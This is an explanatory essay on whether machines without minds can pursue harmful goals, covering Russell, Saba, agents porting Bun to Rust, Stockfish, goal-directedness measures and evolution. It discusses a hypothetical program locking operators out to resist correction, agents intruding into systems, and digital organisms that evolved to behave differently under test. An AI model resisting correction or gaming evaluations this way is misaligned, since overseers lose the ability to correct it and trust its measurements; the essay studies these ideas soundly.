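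Russell describes one way this can go wrong. Suppose a system controls several variables, but its objective depends on only some of them. The system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize extreme values for those variables.

Take a program that divides 100 units of river water between a farm and a village, and suppose that the harvest in tonnes is

harvest = 10 × √w

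where w is the number of units that go to the farm. With 80 units the harvest is about 89 tonnes, and with all 100 it is 100 tonnes. A program scored only on the harvest will give the farm all the water, because the last 20 units still add about 11 tonnes. The village gets nothing. The program has nothing against the villagers, whose water doesn't appear in the formula.

In this case the remedy is easy, because somebody can notice the dry taps and add the village to the score. Russell thinks this gets harder as machines become more capable. Human values are very difficult to write down completely, and he expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. If he is right, a machine could resist correction without feeling any resentment. Levine writes that computers will have no objection if we change their instructions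 to keep ourselves in charge. That is probably true if an objection is a feeling. But a program scored on this year's harvest would score lower if someone changed its instructions in June. If it can predict this and lock the operators out, it has a reason to do so in the only sense that matters to the villagers. Whether real systems do such things is an empirical question that Russell's argument can't settle by itself.

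Searle compared an artificial brain with an artificial heart, which he wrote pumps blood because it duplicates the causal powers of a real one, while a computer model of a heart pumps none. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman objects that an artificial heart duplicates only some of those powers. He doubts, for instance, that it can skip a beat in a moment of terror. It can still help a patient who needs a pump. A machine could likewise duplicate only some of a mind's powers. To be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, it needs the power to choose actions that bring about an outcome, and it may not need any others. Searle was right in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, but a program that controls a gas supply can start a real fire.

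The other book in Searle's review was *The 4th Revolution*, by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. In a letter to the editors, Floridi wrote that digital systems cannot think or know, and that many that now outperform us are "no cleverer than a toaster". He thought the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly enable such systems to achieve. Searle's printed reply discussed Floridi's theory of information but not this point. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), avoids the dispute about machine minds by proposing to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world, whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

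So Bostrom's case does not need malice, but it does need other assumptions that people can reasonably doubt, and MIRI names some of them. Faulty code must be able to do harm in the real world. It must be possible to build a program as good at rearranging the physical world as the best chess programs are at chess. And the program must still be able to do a lot when what the programmers wrote differs from what they wanted. MIRI illustrates the first assumption with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose defective software lost it $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The loss shows that code without malice can do expensive damage, but it isn't clearly a case of harmful pursuit. A defect that sends out a flood of bad orders may be more like the thermostat that short-circuits than the one that keeps the boiler running.

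MIRI also concedes that planning as well as people do might require something like human consciousness. Searle's first premise would then matter, because unconscious machines would be too incompetent to be very dangerous. But it would be hard for Searle to argue this, because he spent years insisting that a system can have capacities without having a mind.

### Saba's argument about plans

Saba does argue that machines without minds are incompetent in a way that keeps them harmless. His post cites work from 2023 and discusses ChatGPT running on the GPT-4 model. Its central argument goes like this:

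1. To be dangerous, and not just a cause of damage, a system must devise a plan to achieve a harmful goal.
2. The plan consists of sub-goals.
3. Before the system moves from one sub-goal to the next, it must know that it has achieved the first.
4. To know this, it must know what is now true that was not true before.
5. Language models cannot decide what is true and what is not.

He concludes that they can't carry out a harmful plan, because they can't tell whether a step has worked.

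Saba defends the last premise by arguing that the models take in huge amounts of text without being able to decide which parts are true, and that they compute only "multiplication and weighted addition". He thinks making them bigger won't help, because the problem comes from their architecture and training.

Saba uses "cause harm" as the goal, but his argument doesn't depend on the goal being harmful. A baker, for example, has to know that the dough has risen before putting it in the oven. If a language model can't tell when it has finished one step and should start the next, it can't reliably complete any long task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. This makes his argument much easier to test than Searle's, because researchers can use a long, harmless task.

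Whether Saba is right that a system must know when it has achieved a sub-goal depends on what "know" means. If knowing requires a conscious mind, the claim is false. A washing machine moves from filling to washing when a pressure sensor registers enough water in the drum. It doesn't know that the drum is full in the way its owner might, but it acts on a signal that is nearly always right. Saba's argument is more interesting if "know" means something like this, so that a system only needs a reliable way to detect whether a step has worked and respond to it. The question is then whether language models can do that.

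### How an agent finds out whether a step has worked

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Saba calls such models "passive", which is fair if nothing happens to the text afterwards. A language-model agent is a program, built around the model, that runs what the model writes and gives the result back to it.

Suppose an agent has to add a feature to a piece of software.

1. The model writes some code, along with a command to compile it. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and it reports an error if the code breaks the rules of the programming language.
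2. The surrounding program runs the compiler, which reports that line 40 uses a piece of text where a number should be.
3. The surrounding program adds this report to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model rewrites line 40 and asks for the compiler again.
5. This time there is no error, and the model goes on to run the tests.

The compiler checks whether line 40 is correct, so the model doesn't have to work that out from its training. The model does have to read the compiler's report and respond sensibly, and it could misread the report. But people also use instruments to find out things they can't judge unaided, such as a thermometer when a cook can't tell by touch whether a chicken is done.

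### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

In 2026 agents of this kind did a very large and harmless programming job. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and for much of the job he used a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that was not yet public.

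The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the stages of the work. Sumner divided it into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each. These 64 agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig code in about two days, and each change went through two reviews meant to find faults. The agents did not use cargo, the tool that builds Rust programs, because of a rule against slow commands, and at the end nothing compiled. Sumner then had Claude fix about 1,600 compiler errors, one unit of the program at a time, which took around 12 hours.

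This sequence is a rough test of Saba's claim. Without a compiler to check their work, the agents produced half a million lines' worth of translation that would not run. Once they had the compiler's reports, they cleared the errors in half a day. A human team that wrote that much without compiling would probably have ended up with plenty of errors too. Still, the agents did what Saba says language models can't do, which is to find out that something is false, change it, and find out that it is now true.

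Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so Bun's test suite, which had a million assertions, provided a further check. An assertion states what a program should do in some case, for example that counting the letters in "milk" should give 4. The suite didn't depend on the programming language, so the same tests could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. In passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Sumner says that he hadn't expected the experiment to work. A few days in, a large share of the tests were passing, and he decided to adopt the result, which added more than a million lines of code.

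For most of the 11 days the project took, and afterwards, Sumner watched the agents work, read the outputs himself to look for bugs, and told Claude to change the procedure when something was going wrong. He had also chosen the goal and the way to divide the work, so we can't tell from his account how far the agents would have got without him. Perhaps they would have repeated some mistake thousands of times. But he could hardly have judged for himself whether every step had succeeded, with 64 agents working at once and 1,600 errors cleared in about 12 hours.

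According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the new version of Bun since 17 June. It started 10 per cent faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun, which convinced him that Anthropic was using the port. His check makes it hard to dismiss the project as a demonstration that failed in use, though it doesn't show that the port is free of bugs.

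### What remains of Saba's point

Saba was right that a language model needs some way to find out what its actions have changed, and that a model which only produces text doesn't have one. But he was wrong to treat this as a permanent limit on any system built from such a model. A programmer can provide a way by connecting the model to a compiler. Even an ordinary chatbot user does this to a small extent by pasting an error message back into the conversation.

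Bun was also an unusually favourable case, because the old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, and a million assertions could check whether the two matched. Someone trying to win an election in two years' time gets unreliable polls and conflicting advice, and may not learn which of their early steps worked until the votes are counted. An agent with a plan like that could easily believe it had achieved a sub-goal when it hadn't, and build the rest of the plan on the mistake. In such cases, Saba's point is still a reason to expect agents to be much worse at some long tasks than at others. But people face the same difficulty, and some of them still carry out long plans.

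Some harmful tasks give feedback as clear as a compiler's. Someone breaking into a computer system tries a password and sees at once whether it works, which is relevant to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent can also do harm because it is mistaken about what is true. For example, a coding agent might wipe a live database because it can't tell it from a spare copy.

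## Whether a chess program wants to win

Saba argued that a machine can't carry out a plan unless it can tell whether each step has worked. Chess programs can tell, because they always have the exact position on the board. They also compare positions that might arise several moves later, whereas the sound-guided torpedo responded only to where the ship was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the chess program Stockfish to explain what they mean by saying that a machine wants something. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to the Stockfish project's website, Marco Costalba created the program in November 2008 by adapting an earlier one called Glaurung, and it is still among the strongest in the world.

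### How an engine picks a move

A chess engine picks its moves by searching a tree of moves and replies, much as Samuel's checkers program did. The simplest way to score a position is to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtract the opponent's total from the engine's own.

Suppose the two sides are level and an enemy bishop is attacking the engine's queen. The engine compares three moves, with two possible replies to each.

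| Engine's move | Score if the opponent captures what it can | Score if the opponent makes a quiet move | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes a pawn | −8 (bishop takes queen) | +1 | −8 |
| Queen retreats | 0 (nothing to capture) | 0 | 0 |
| Queen moves sideways, leaving a pawn unguarded | −1 (opponent takes the pawn) | 0 | −1 |

The engine values each move at the lowest score any reply could lead to, on the assumption that the opponent will play the best reply. It then picks the move with the highest value, which here is the retreat. Programmers call this method minimax. Anyone watching would say that the engine had defended its queen, and the program picked the retreat because its value, 0, is higher than −8.

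Traps arise the same way when the engine searches one move further. Suppose that after the sideways move, taking the pawn exposes the opponent's queen to capture. That branch now scores −1 + 9 = +8. If the opponent leaves the pawn alone, the engine can win a pawn elsewhere, for a score of +1. The lower score, +1, beats the retreat's 0, so the engine leaves the pawn unguarded. An opponent who looks only one move ahead will take it and lose the queen.

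A person who set this trap might hope that the opponent would fall into it. The engine's calculation includes no such hope, because it assumes the opponent will play the best reply. The engine picks the move because it gains a pawn even against that reply.

Real engines do this on a much larger scale. On the chess site Lichess, a hobbyist describes writing an engine that examines between 40,000 and 200,000 positions a second. The hobbyist, who wanted the engine to avoid checkmate whenever it could, scored the loss of a king as minus infinity. Stockfish scores positions with a small neural network instead of counting pieces, and it skips branches that can't affect the choice, but it also searches a tree and compares numbers.

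Stockfish shows both marks of goal-directed behaviour. It wins from many openings, and when an opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Someone could call its scores desires, but we can explain every move without doing so.

### "Between you and your dictionary"

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that lists what Stockfish does, such as defending its pieces and laying traps, and says "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". They reply "That's between you and your dictionary" to the question of whether it really wants to.

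Dictionaries leave it fairly open whether a chess program can want to win. Cheung notes in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that "want" first meant to lack something, and that people still say a motor wants a tune-up. People also say the cat wants in when they hear it scratching at the door, without asking what it feels. Cheung quotes a similar definition by Gowers, who uses "want" to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" acquired in training, not felt urges.

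In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI may or may not have feelings like ours. By "wants" they mean that it will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. This is close to what this discussion calls goal-directed behaviour, with foresight added.

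*The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats wanting in this sense as a matter of degree. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down would begin to. A thermostat comes slightly closer to wanting than the rock does, though it will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F.

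Some animals are hardly more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a digger wasp leaves a captured cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she goes inside to check it. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he could make her repeat this forty times. A wasp in another colony seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Stockfish can predict and search, unlike a thermostat, but it doesn't change its method after a failure as that wasp apparently did.

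Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce more of this behaviour because it works. Any successful chess engine will protect its queen, since engines that don't will lose. They conclude that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want". The argument is more convincing for chess, where nearly every win requires countering an opponent's moves, than for tasks a system could do well by following a fixed procedure.

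Their supplement also helps answer Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. IBM's engineers built the chess computer Deep Blue because they wanted to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and become famous. Deep Blue, not the engineers, searched through the possible moves, and it wasn't trying to make anyone famous. Kasparov couldn't have predicted its moves even if he had known everything the engineers wanted.

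### Metaphor and prediction

Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post of 1 October apparently by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviews the book and objects that it "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". The post argues that a computer follows simple instructions and has no wants or desires. Those instructions can produce behaviour too complicated for us to understand, but our failure to understand it is not evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". The post treats malicious or over-trusting people as a greater concern.

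Stockfish can be described both by its mechanism and as wanting to win. Someone who knows that it uses minimax can predict that it will save its queen, and so can someone who says it wants to win. The post is right that we can't infer anything about a machine's desires from its complexity. But it grants that training can produce goal-oriented behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares need "want" to mean little more than that. The post denies independent agency, which seems to mean having ends of one's own, but a chess engine has no ends of its own and still beats almost everyone who plays it.

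The post also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can predict every program's output from its code. One commenter uses this against the post, arguing that if we often can't predict a system by reading its code, we may have to ask what it is trying to do, which is Dennett's intentional stance. The theorem doesn't prove that this will work, and people do understand many programs by reading them. But reading the code helps little with a neural network that has billions of learned numbers, and asking what outcomes its training rewarded may be the best method available.

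An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet criticizes the dictionary remark. It accuses people like Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating from predicting that AI would develop malign intentions to insisting that it doesn't matter whether it does. The essay argues that it does matter "predictively" whether an AI is conscious and whether it wants anything, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if the machines become conscious.

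This objection is better than a complaint about vocabulary, because Yudkowsky and Soares care about prediction too, but it fails in chess. Two copies of Stockfish running the same search would play the same moves even if only one of them felt a desire to win.

The objection is stronger when we look beyond the moves themselves. We expect a person who wants to win at chess to do more than play well. They may practise at night, sulk after a defeat or be tempted to cheat, and they will probably object if somebody clears the pieces away halfway through. None of this follows from Stockfish's search, so anyone who says that Stockfish wants to win should not assume it. If a more capable machine did behave like this, the cause might be real desires or training that rewarded such behaviour. The essay would need to show that only real desires could produce it.

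### Measuring goal-directedness

People who disagree about what wanting is may still be able to measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

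The method starts with a guess about the goal, written as a utility U, which is a number saying how good each outcome would be. It then imagines an agent that pursues this goal with some degree of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this imaginary agent takes action a with probability

p(a) = e^(β × U(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × U) over all the actions)

The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. With n possible actions, the measure is

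MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(action taken) − log(1/n)]

The measure averages over what the real system does, adding the terms together if there are several decisions. It therefore shows how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than a blind guess would.

Take an agent that chooses between two actions and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time.

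1. Give the better action a utility of +1 and the worse one −1.
2. Find the β that fits best. With β = log 3, or about 1.1, e^β is 3 and e^(−β) is 1/3. The imaginary agent then picks the better action with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 1/3) = 0.9, which matches.
3. Score this prediction: 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325.
4. Score a blind guess: log 0.5 = −0.693.
5. Subtract: −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368.

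The highest possible score for a choice between two actions is 0.693, which an agent gets by always picking the better one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores only 0.19. An agent that picks the *worse* action 90 per cent of the time scores 0.368, because the measure reflects how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. Scores can be higher when there are more actions to choose from. If an engine always plays the single best of 30 legal moves, each move adds log 30, or about 3.4.

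This calculation has no term for belief, feeling or consciousness. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards zero as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

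The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If a system is steering towards an outcome the researcher left out, the score may be misleadingly low. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may also stop predicting it in another.

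In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would accept cream cheese. They also point out that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

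That may be true, but a description that fits a program's behavior well is often enough to act on. We can't tell from a single game whether Stockfish is steering towards any win or a quick one, and perhaps there is no fact of the matter. On either description, we would expect it to take an undefended queen. The uncertainty is more serious when two descriptions fit everything a system has done so far but lead us to different predictions about what it will do next.

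### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

Researchers gave models simulated blocks to stack. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that was often slightly wrong but could be used any number of times. The researchers tested each skill separately to work out how well the model could do if it fully used its abilities. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, the model could build an 18 cm tower by fully using its abilities, and it actually builds a 17 cm one. It has gained 2 cm over random choice out of a possible 3 cm, so its score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

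"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, the score for a model that fully uses its abilities toward a goal. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. In a simple test of persistence, the tower fell and the model could give up or rebuild it. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

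These models are old by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be following a habit of brevity learned in training, in which case a low score for building towers would not mean that it was pursuing no goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes pursued something other than its assigned goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. They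 suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

They also trained separate programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many of its failures may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a weak tendency to head for the target. But when they altered this activity in a single layer, the model's moves did not reliably change, so it isn't clear that the map guides them.

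*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a list of small programming jobs and looked inside it just before it began the next one. From 122 of its components, they could produce an English description of the coming job, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. The description was right about 90 per cent of the time three tokens (words or parts of words) before the job began. When they copied the same internal pattern into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language, it usually carried out the same operation in that language.

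This is plasticity, and the researchers traced it to something inside the machine. Their definition of a goal draws partly on Bratman's theory of intention but treats a goal as a functional state, so their result leaves open whether the model has a mind. They also found that models of this size do not robustly recover from unexpected obstacles. The model seems not to hold on to its goal as a person does. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly rereads its instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out what remains.

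Some researchers want to use tests like these in regulation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. The scheme puts a purely reactive system at level 0 for purpose and one that keeps its goal through distractions at level 3. They call this measure "intentionality", but a system could reach level 3 by persistence alone, whether or not it had intentions.

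### What Stockfish cannot do

Stockfish is extremely good at steering towards a goal but almost completely harmless, because it can affect the world only by choosing legal chess moves. If its operator closes the program one move before checkmate, it does nothing to prevent this, because no chess move can keep the program running and its score covers only the board.

The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues against reasoning from chess engines to dangerous machines. Many different goals look like trying to win when the only possible actions are chess moves, but few of them would still look like it in the wider world. Training can't favour those few, because any part of the network that dealt with the world outside chess would waste computing power. This is a good reason not to expect a better Stockfish to try to win by means outside the game, such as bribing referees. One reply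 is that nobody expects this, and that the worry is about systems whose training isn't confined to a narrow domain.

Gowers allows for this difference in his estimate of the risk. As Cheung reports it, he multiplies three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it can do so if it wants to. He puts the first at "basically 100%", using his behavioural definition of wanting. Stockfish would clearly have wants by that definition, but the other two probabilities would be practically zero.

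Stockfish is limited by the moves it searches and what its score counts, and a programmer can change both. Suppose an engine could also send commands to the computer running its opponent, and its search included those commands. If crashing the opponent's program counted as a win, minimax would pick the crash whenever it scored higher than any chess move. The engine would not need a new desire to do this. Language-model agents already have a much wider choice of actions than Stockfish.

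## Natural selection and antibiotic resistance

Natural selection keeps producing bacteria that survive antibiotics, although nobody designed them to and the people who make the drugs want the opposite. Resistant bacteria therefore differ from the torpedo, the boat and Stockfish, whose goals a defender of the argument from missing intentions can attribute to their human makers.

### Variation, inheritance and survival

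Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. Dennett thought evolution would happen wherever these conditions hold. Lehman, Clune and colleagues agree in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) and point out that no particular molecule is necessary, so computer programs can evolve too.

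A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing. It occasionally makes a copying error, and a few of these errors alter the protein that an antibiotic attacks, so the drug works less well. These errors occur whether or not the bacterium needs them. Its descendants inherit the altered protein, and when a doctor gives the drug, they keep dividing while other bacteria die.

Selection can defeat a countermeasure without anybody planning it. When a treatment kills most of the bacteria, the survivors produce the next generation. If the doctor changes the drug, the new drug selects among the bacteria in the same way.

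Suppose a patient carries a billion susceptible bacteria and 10 that happen to resist the drug. Each day during treatment, the number of susceptible bacteria falls by 90%, while the number of resistant ones grows tenfold.

| Day | Susceptible | Resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | about 1 billion |
| 2 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10 million |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
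| 6 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 10 million |
| 8 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 | about 1 billion |

On day 4 the patient has a five-thousandth of the original number of bacteria and probably feels much better. By day 8 the infection is as large as it was at the start, and the drug hardly affects it.

The general rule is

resistant ÷ susceptible after t days = starting ratio × (daily growth of resistant ÷ daily growth of susceptible)^t

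Here the daily growth factors are 10 and 0.1, so the ratio rises a hundredfold each day. It starts at 1 to 100 million and reaches 1 to 1 after four days.

The same rule can also make resistance rarer. Resistance often slows growth, so suppose that without the drug, resistant bacteria multiply ninefold a day and susceptible ones tenfold. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria then shrinks by a tenth each day, and after about 44 days an even mixture has only one resistant bacterium for every hundred susceptible ones.

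People can also exploit the fact that selection works only on variants that already exist. If one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A, and an unrelated mutation makes one in 100 million resist drug B, then only one in 10 million billion resists both. A patient with a billion bacteria almost certainly has none that resist both, which is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

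### Ten days on a giant plate

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filmed bacteria becoming resistant. They built a 120 by 60 cm dish and filled it with bands of black agar, a jelly on which bacteria grow, under a softer layer that the bacteria could swim through. The bands at the ends contained no antibiotic, and the dose rose towards the middle.

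The successive bands held 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim that stops ordinary *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from growing. For a second antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they held 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 times the dose of that drug that stops the bacterium from growing.

The researchers put *E. coli* in the drug-free bands. The bacteria spread until they came to a dose that stopped them. Then a mutant that could grow in the next band appeared along the edge, and its descendants spread until the following band stopped them. The bacteria took 10 days to cover the strongest trimethoprim band and 12 days to cover the strongest ciprofloxacin band. Bacteria sampled from those bands withstood about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin, as their ancestors.

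The bacteria became resistant through different mutations. The gene for the enzyme that trimethoprim attacks mutated most often, but Baym and colleagues also found repeated mutations in genes that help bacteria cope with general stress, and in three genes not usually associated with the drug. When they disabled those three in the original strain, it became more resistant. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment with the same kind of plate, in which bacteria crossed five rising doses of ampicillin in nine days. They became more than 400 times as resistant, about as resistant as strains that doctors find in patients.

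When Baym and colleagues put the drug-free region right next to a very high dose of antibiotic, the bacteria never adapted to the high dose. Some partly resistant mutants appeared at the border, where the drug had spread and thinned out, but they got no further. When there was a band of intermediate strength between the two regions, the mutants' descendants could reach the high dose and survive there, unless the band was too strong.

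The researchers also found mutants behind the advancing edge that were more resistant than the bacteria leading it. These mutants could not spread because their relatives surrounded them and had used up the food. When the researchers moved three of them ahead of the edge, the mutants grew where the leading bacteria could not. Someone planning the advance would have moved them forward at the start, but selection cannot do this, and the less resistant bacteria continued to lead.

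Baym and colleagues did not intend the plate to model a hospital. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which reports an experiment on a smaller version, notes that such experiments follow a single laboratory strain and leave out the genes that bacteria pass to one another. Those genes do much to spread resistance among patients, so bacteria outside the laboratory probably have more ways to become resistant than the plate shows.

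### Deaths from resistant infections

In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimate that bacterial resistance caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 (range 1.00 to 1.28 million). This figure counts people who would have lived if the same infections had responded to the drugs. They also estimate that 4.71 million deaths were "associated" with resistance, which counts people who would have lived if they had had no infection at all.

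The smaller figure better measures the harm that resistance adds. It depends on statistical models because many countries have little or no data.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over but fell by more than half among children under five. Naghavi and colleagues take the fall as evidence that preventing infections works. They forecast 1.91 million deaths directly from resistance in 2050. In November 2026 the World Health Organization was still using the study's projection of 39 million such deaths between 2025 and 2050, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques : l'OMS alerte sur un risque de 39 millions de morts* (2026).

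The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates 50,800 deaths a year in the United States alone, according to Discover's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million*. That count covers slightly different deaths from the global figure because it includes those from fungi and more than 11,000 from *C. diff*, a gut infection that usually isn't drug-resistant but that antibiotic use makes more common.

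### Digital organisms that played dead

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like deception. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand stories from researchers who had watched computer programs evolve in unexpected ways. One came from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster.

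Ofria wanted to know how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations. Improvements in copying speed interfered with his study, so he tried to remove them.

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in an isolated test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

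Copying speeds then stopped rising for a while, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, so the system left them alone.

Lehman and colleagues don't describe each mutation, but it could have happened like this. Suppose an organism makes 10 copies an hour. One mutant makes 12, and the system deletes it. A second mutant has an error that stops it from copying itself when it receives the test inputs, but it still makes 10 copies an hour outside the test. It survives, though it has no advantage over its parent. Then one of its offspring acquires the mutation for 12 copies an hour. This offspring also makes no copies in the test, so it isn't faster than its parent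 there, and the system keeps it. Outside the test, its descendants gradually outnumber those of the other organisms.

A person who hid their abilities from an examiner would need some idea of what the examiner wanted and what would happen if they were caught. These organisms needed only a rule to stop copying themselves when they received certain inputs, with no representation of Ofria, the test or deletion. The rule spread because the deletions removed fast copiers that lacked it and left those that had it.

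Ofria next varied the test inputs to match the ordinary environment. The organisms' speeds still rose, because some performed the tasks that increased speed at random times. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could speed up afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the ordinary environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

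The researchers who compiled these stories chose them from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But one case is enough to show that something can evade a test without intending to.

### Okasha on agents in evolution

It is natural to say that the organisms "wanted" to avoid deletion. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists are justified in talking like this. According to the University of Bristol's page on the book, he uses "agential thinking" to mean treating an evolved organism as an agent that pursues a goal, such as survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for achieving that goal.

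Okasha distinguishes this from treating the evolutionary process itself as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes the popular version of this second idea, in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha's defence applies mainly to talk about organisms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that for it to apply, an organism must show "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits serve the single goal of enhancing its fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, while genes and groups usually don't.

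A bacterium meets this standard well. Its flagellum moves it toward food, its repair enzymes keep its DNA usable, and its pumps expel poisons, all of which help it survive and divide. The population on Baym's plate meets it poorly, because its lineages blocked one another and some of the most resistant bacteria starved behind less resistant relatives. So a biologist has good reason to say that a bacterium is trying to survive, and much less reason to say that evolution is trying to make bacteria resistant.

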